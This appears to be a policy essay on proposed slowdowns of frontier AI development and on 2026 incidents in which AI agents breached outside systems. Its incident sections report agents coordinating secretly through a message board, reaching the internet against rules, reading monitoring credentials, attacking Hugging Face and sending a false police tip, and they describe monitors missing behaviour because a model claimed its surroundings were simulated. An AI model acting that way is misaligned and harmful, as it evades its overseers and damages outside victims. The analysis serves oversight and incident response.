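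Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should now improve their models more slowly, though they should not stop training them. Two developments had persuaded him. AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which he thought might advance faster than people could understand it, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

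He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

Amodei says he did not support a pause in 2023 because nobody then had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these faults, and he thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger.

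### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay that outlined a law and described what Anthropic had already done. He said no incident had prompted the six-week delay, which applied to pretraining (the long first stage of training) for the company's next model. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

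Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

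A simple calculation shows why the comparison fits. The table gives how many generations a company could complete in a year if each model helps to build the next and that work can't start until the wait is over.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

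If developing a model takes 120 days, Anthropic's 14-day wait makes little difference. If automation cut that time to 10 days, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of model generations by nine-tenths. The rule therefore restricts companies most in the situation that Amodei fears. Its effect would be smaller in practice than the table shows, because a company could continue its research with the previous model during the wait. The rule also doesn't limit how large a step each new model can be.

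One provision of the proposed law would bar companies from training or deploying increasingly capable models unless they met safety standards that match the models' capabilities, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. The other provisions cover risk assessments, tests and audits that could block an unsafe model, and evaluators inside each company.

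On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, they argue that human control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (summarised in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). The limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

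OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of a half and an eighth has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen each word from four equally likely options, and a lower perplexity is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on this measure, although rivals could learn from what it publishes.

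Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly, which makes it convenient for a threshold. But companies would have to use the same test text, split it into words or parts of words the same way, and make sure no model had seen it in training. Further training or better tools can also make a model better at hacking without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI accepts that regulators would need other evaluations alongside perplexity. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

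### Rivals that keep going

One reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause pledge was that rivals would likely keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer to slow down together. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a company that thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if it gets there first and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But each rival may also think it is the careful one and make the same calculation, and then they will all race.

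The evidence from the autumn mostly supports this objection. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, but this followed an incident. The company says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it does not know whether rivals follow comparable standards.

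Staged release has the same problem. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei writes, a second company will soon have a model as capable as the one the first is withholding. The buffer then lasts only as long as both companies restrict access. A domestic law could solve this among American companies, which is the best argument for Amodei's legally required wait over Anthropic's voluntary one.

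The 90-day wait would not bind China. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, two to four such waits would use up an American lead of 6 to 12 months. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy, and because Amodei would keep the export controls on chips. Still, the prospects for an agreement looked poor in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic had accepted in June that a real slowdown would need well-funded developers in several countries to agree.

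A short delay is therefore easier to justify than a long one. A company can bear a six-week delay even if no other company does the same. Those six weeks help defenders somewhat whatever China does, provided that no equally capable model is already available.

### Delays with no fixed end

Temporary rules can last for decades, as the saccharin warning did. None of the November proposals has a firm end. Anthropic will extend its six weeks if it is not satisfied in January, an agency could extend the legal wait, and OpenAI's limits would rise only as confidence grew. Officials will attract more blame for wrongly letting a model through than for extending a wait needlessly, so each extension is likely to look prudent.

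Some politicians want a permanent rule anyway. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. They think pacing is too weak. If a system could not be controlled, waiting 90 days would not help, so their disagreement with Amodei is about whether developers can learn to control such systems. Amodei believes they can, but thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he asserts this without arguing for it.

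Restrictions aimed at misuse have a natural end point. In the hospital example, the restriction is no longer needed once the defence is installed, and it becomes pointless once an equally capable model is freely available. A law could state both conditions and set an expiry date in case officials never confirm that either has been met. To get an extension, an agency would have to say which defences were unfinished, who was working on them and how much more time was needed. Toner's objection to permanent nonproliferation, that enforcement gets more intrusive as the ability gets cheaper, applies to any extension granted without these details.

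### Companies that propose their own rules

Anthropic has an obvious financial interest in these rules. It listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already pointed out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed for the listing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why a company that is ahead should set the pace. Freedom Bunker quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who thinks rules that only rich companies can follow would let incumbents keep everyone else out.

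A uniform wait would also tend to protect the leader. If every company must wait 90 days, a company that is three months ahead keeps its lead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay was published, although Tech Trenches notes that a large stock index added the company that day, so funds that follow the index had to buy its shares.

Other parts of the proposal would cost Anthropic money. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company that only wanted a monopoly would probably ask for the opposite. He also writes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. The rules may be good for both Anthropic and the public, and legislators can judge them without deciding what his motives are.

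Outsiders can only partly check what the companies do. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and the company decides when its security is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to verify, since Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Evaluators inside the company could examine both, but thezvi says the companies have not given them the full access they promised. A wait required by law would need inspectors with a right to see training schedules and records of how a company uses its newest model.

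### What the time is for

In 2023 Amodei asked what to do with the extra time, and that question is a good test of the proposals. His answer for developers is that they can secure their models' parameters, study misbehaviour and improve alignment. The 18,000 repairs are evidence that Anthropic used its six weeks, though the count does not show how many of the issues were serious.

It is much less clear what everyone else would do with the time. A rule that keeps a new model out of AI research for 90 days includes no tasks for a hospital or a vaccine factory, and neither would know which danger to prepare for unless the developer told them. Toner lists defences but doesn't specify who would pay for them or when they would be ready. The restriction and the list need to be combined. When a developer finds a dangerous ability, it could give a government institute and the likely targets a confidential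 description within days, and the institute could publish a list of defences, stating who is responsible for each one, its budget and when it should be ready.

Suppose such a list has three items: a repair that software firms need one month to write, one month of testing, and four months of installation in hospitals. A two-month restriction would cover only the writing and testing. Officials could lengthen the restriction, but it might be cheaper to pay for extra technicians and cut installation to two months. To compare these options, they need the list before the restriction begins.

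## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about readiness

AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 that tested how prepared they were. In the cases they have described in most detail, agents working on a test reached external systems that their operators had never meant them to touch. The operators were among the richest AI companies, and some already had monitoring, response staff and stored records.

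### How long each incident went unnoticed

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and Anthropic's later assessment, which added a fourth incident. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the police's account of the Philadelphia case. The Medicare and Google entries are less certain because they rely on the security executive's opinion piece in TechRadar. The Meta entry comes from *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. A dash means that these accounts give no date.

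| Incident | Occurred | Operator found it | Those affected were told | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (by Hugging Face), 21 July (by OpenAI) |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June | — | 84 days later | By October |
| Claude models breach three organisations during tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
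| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaches outside systems during a test | January | August | — | September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | October |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Confirmed about four months later | — | By October |
| A Meta model breaches an outside system | — | — | — | Early August |

Where the dates are known, most of the delay came before the operator noticed the incident. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its April breaches and three days to start telling the victims. The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic told the police nine days after finding it. Deadlines in incident reporting laws run from discovery, so they can shorten only the delay after it. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the false tip, the police would have waited 75 days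 instead of 81. The 84 days in the Medicare case may include delay both before and after discovery.

Late notice can also mean that evidence is lost, because many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, according to TechRadar. On that schedule, the Australian government would have had six days left to save its records of the intrusion when OpenAI told it, and the companies that Gemini reached in May would probably have lost theirs. A likely target can reduce this problem without help from any AI company by keeping its logs for a year.

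### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. On 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another in a shared system and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared system, responders found that agents had taken control of it.

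On 5 July the team did much of what American agencies would recommend in October. It took the system offline, preserved the evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within hours. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognise how much the agents were coordinating, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The team had closed one route to the internet, but the restarted agents were still looking for others. Agents were online again just after midnight on 8 July, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board that week.

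The missed warnings may also have made the agents' behavior worse. OpenAI found that the research model behind most of the attack had trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. Training sometimes rewarded the model for probing systems outside its task, and this probing became more common during one of the training runs. Late detection can therefore make a fault worse when the model is still training.

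Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. According to the company's timeline, a monitor raised an alarm at 12:03, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. OpenAI has since told staff to pause any activity behind a top-priority alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, and provided they could tell which test to stop, staff would have stopped the agents by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

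OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company tested the monitor on an incident it already understood. In a similar test by Anthropic, new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that relied on the model's reasoning missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. Operators therefore need at least one monitor that judges an agent by its actions, regardless of what the agent writes about them.

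### What the victims had ready

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, changed some of the stolen credentials and told the public on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. It had also recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The Record reports that when Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse them with frontier models, the models' safety filters blocked the work. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

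A worldwide ban on open weights could have left the defenders without their substitute model. AI companies could vet security teams in advance so that their filters don't block defenders during an attack.

Neither company could identify the cause on its own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face recognised two of these credentials as ones it had already replaced, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI system. The companies could make this match only because both had kept evidence and were willing to compare it.

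Some ordinary defences worked even though nobody had designed them for AI agents. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and the registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 systems. In Philadelphia, a spam filter caught the false tip before it reached investigators. These cases support Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for defences that work whatever the source of the threat. But such defences are uneven. Anthropic's first report covered three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

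### Anthropic's search through its own records

Anthropic began to review its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its store of old transcripts helped most. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1 percent sample of those runs would have had a 94 percent chance of missing all six, and a 10 percent sample would have missed them all more than half the time.

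Anthropic was already working to improve its security before July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large effort that began in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Anthropic admits that its security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. This fits the pattern Wildavsky described, since the company put great effort into guarding against the dangers it expected, and the breaches came through a partner's misconfigured test.

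The July search was incomplete as well. In August Anthropic found the January incident in transcripts it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it thought the breaches were closer to operational failures, because the models had been told they were offline and wrote that the systems they met were simulated. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. One research model had stopped by itself after realising that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of that test.

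Early disclosure was still worth the risk of error, because Hugging Face's notice helped OpenAI identify its own agents, and OpenAI's notice led Anthropic to search. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a sensible way to divide the work, in which a narrow first inquiry can publish the basic facts quickly and a longer one can then establish the cause.

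### Whether a restriction would have prevented them

Most of these incidents happened while companies were training or testing models, so rules about release would have come too late to prevent them. The table shows how three broad restrictions and one targeted precaution would have applied to the three best-documented groups of cases.

| Rule already in force | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's test breaches | False police tip |
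|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Proof of safety before release | No effect | No effect | Unlikely to help |
| Moratorium on training frontier models | Prevents it if research models are covered | Prevents them if the limit is low enough | Probably no effect |
| Isolation and live monitoring of tests | Probably prevents it | Probably prevents them | Monitoring might help, but the task needed live websites |

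A proof-of-safety rule might even have added to the danger, because demanding more evidence would probably lead to more of these cybersecurity tests. Companies run them before releasing a model, and they switch off the usual safeguards to measure its full ability. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, which happened in tests run without such safeguards.

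A moratorium could have prevented the worst cases, but only with the right limit. A rule against training models larger than those on sale would not have covered the research model in the Hugging Face attack, which was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model customers could already use.

Narrower measures had a better chance of preventing the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that agents were more likely to leave the permitted area when a task was impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each task can be solved, check that the network is closed and state the limits as instructions. The same network check would probably have prevented Meta's incident, which Meta blamed on a testing company's mistake. According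 to TechRadar, the Medicare and Google incidents also happened during training or evaluation, so rules on releasing models would probably not have covered them. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the victims and Google took about four months, which suggests that the companies either monitored those agents poorly or were slow to report what they found.

A moratorium would have given up a great deal to prevent the harm that actually occurred. Its advocates can reply that the incidents matter mainly as evidence about more capable agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If they are right, isolating agents will protect outsiders for a while, but the case for restricting some training will grow as isolation becomes less reliable.

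### What outsiders could check

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that caused the incidents. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face attack over six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. The three missed warnings all came before 7 July, so the account of the most important response failures comes from OpenAI itself.

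Anthropic has given METR broader terms for its four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. But members of Congress complain, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, that Anthropic was unwilling to provide information they had requested.

Disclosing incidents can also hurt a company. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that a non-profit group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Companies that search hard and publish what they find will look worse than companies that don't, so the number of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of which company is safest. The total number of incidents is also uncertain. The four companies had disclosed roughly 30 cases by October, and the TechRadar author's own count of more than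 80 is a lead for investigators to check.

The incidents also lack a comparison group. Nobody has published a list of attempted breaches that monitors stopped in time, and no similar company ran the same tests without a response team. We can therefore learn from the cases which defences failed, but little about how often defences succeed. None of the incidents was a catastrophe either. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and the victims could replace stolen credentials. The record is therefore useful for threats like the software flaw, but much less useful for a pathogen.

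One of the METR investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This is a personal view, and companies have disclosed several more incidents since, but that possibility is a good reason to learn from the near-misses without waiting for a larger and more reliable sample.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies stopped some of their work after the July incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's pauses, which partly concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

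| What stopped | How long | What had to happen before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Varied by project | Each project had to meet new security rules |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | More evidence from smaller runs that the model behaves as intended |
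| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Briefly for internal tests, longer for external ones | Live monitoring and better isolation, with commitments from outside partners |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | A live monitor, or a manual review |

The companies used the pauses to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. These measures may cost more than the pauses did. A two-week pause takes up about 4 percent of a year, whereas OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, for as long as it continues. *Cybersecurity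 concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) suggests that the extra computing could eventually raise prices.

Some conditions for resuming were easier to check than others. An auditor could confirm that a project had moved to an isolated system, but OpenAI did not state how much "more evidence" of good behaviour would be enough.

Pausing also needed preparation. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved in the attack, but on 29 July it found another copy in use. American lawmakers have since stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but an order to stop a model works only if the company knows where every copy is running.

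Incidents continued after the pauses, and another one led to OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic's pauses covered cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training, so they did not affect the automated process that had sent the false tip. Anthropic shut that process down only on 28 September, after discovering the tip. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed its own pauses 12 days later.

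Newer models do better in a simulation of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, but they still need containment. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of trials, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

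### Response or precaution

Whether a pause after an incident is response or precaution depends on what it covers. When OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, it was containing a system that had already done harm. The two-week pause covered other models, which makes it mostly precaution. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its unreleased model Astra. Its safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that threshold, so the pause was partly the company keeping an if-then commitment, at least for two weeks and for some of its work.

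Anthropic's measures also included both response and targeted precaution. It responded to signs of a breach by stopping its cybersecurity tests the day it found them. As a targeted precaution, it then paused training environments where no breach had occurred, because the same fault might appear there. Its delay of November was also a targeted precaution.

A company can lift a pause that responds to a fault once it has repaired the fault and replayed the incident against the new controls. A precautionary pause concerns harm that has not happened, so the company has no incident to replay and needs to decide beforehand what evidence will be enough to lift the pause.

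A pause after a near-miss can be both a response and a precaution. On 5 July OpenAI had a compromised system, a team working on it and no known victim outside the company. If it had kept the cyber tests switched off until it understood how the agents were communicating, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened that week. The pause would have been a response to the failure of OpenAI's own system and a precaution for everyone else. Under OpenAI's revised response plan, unauthorised coordination between agents will be a reason to escalate an incident. That reason would have applied by 26 May.
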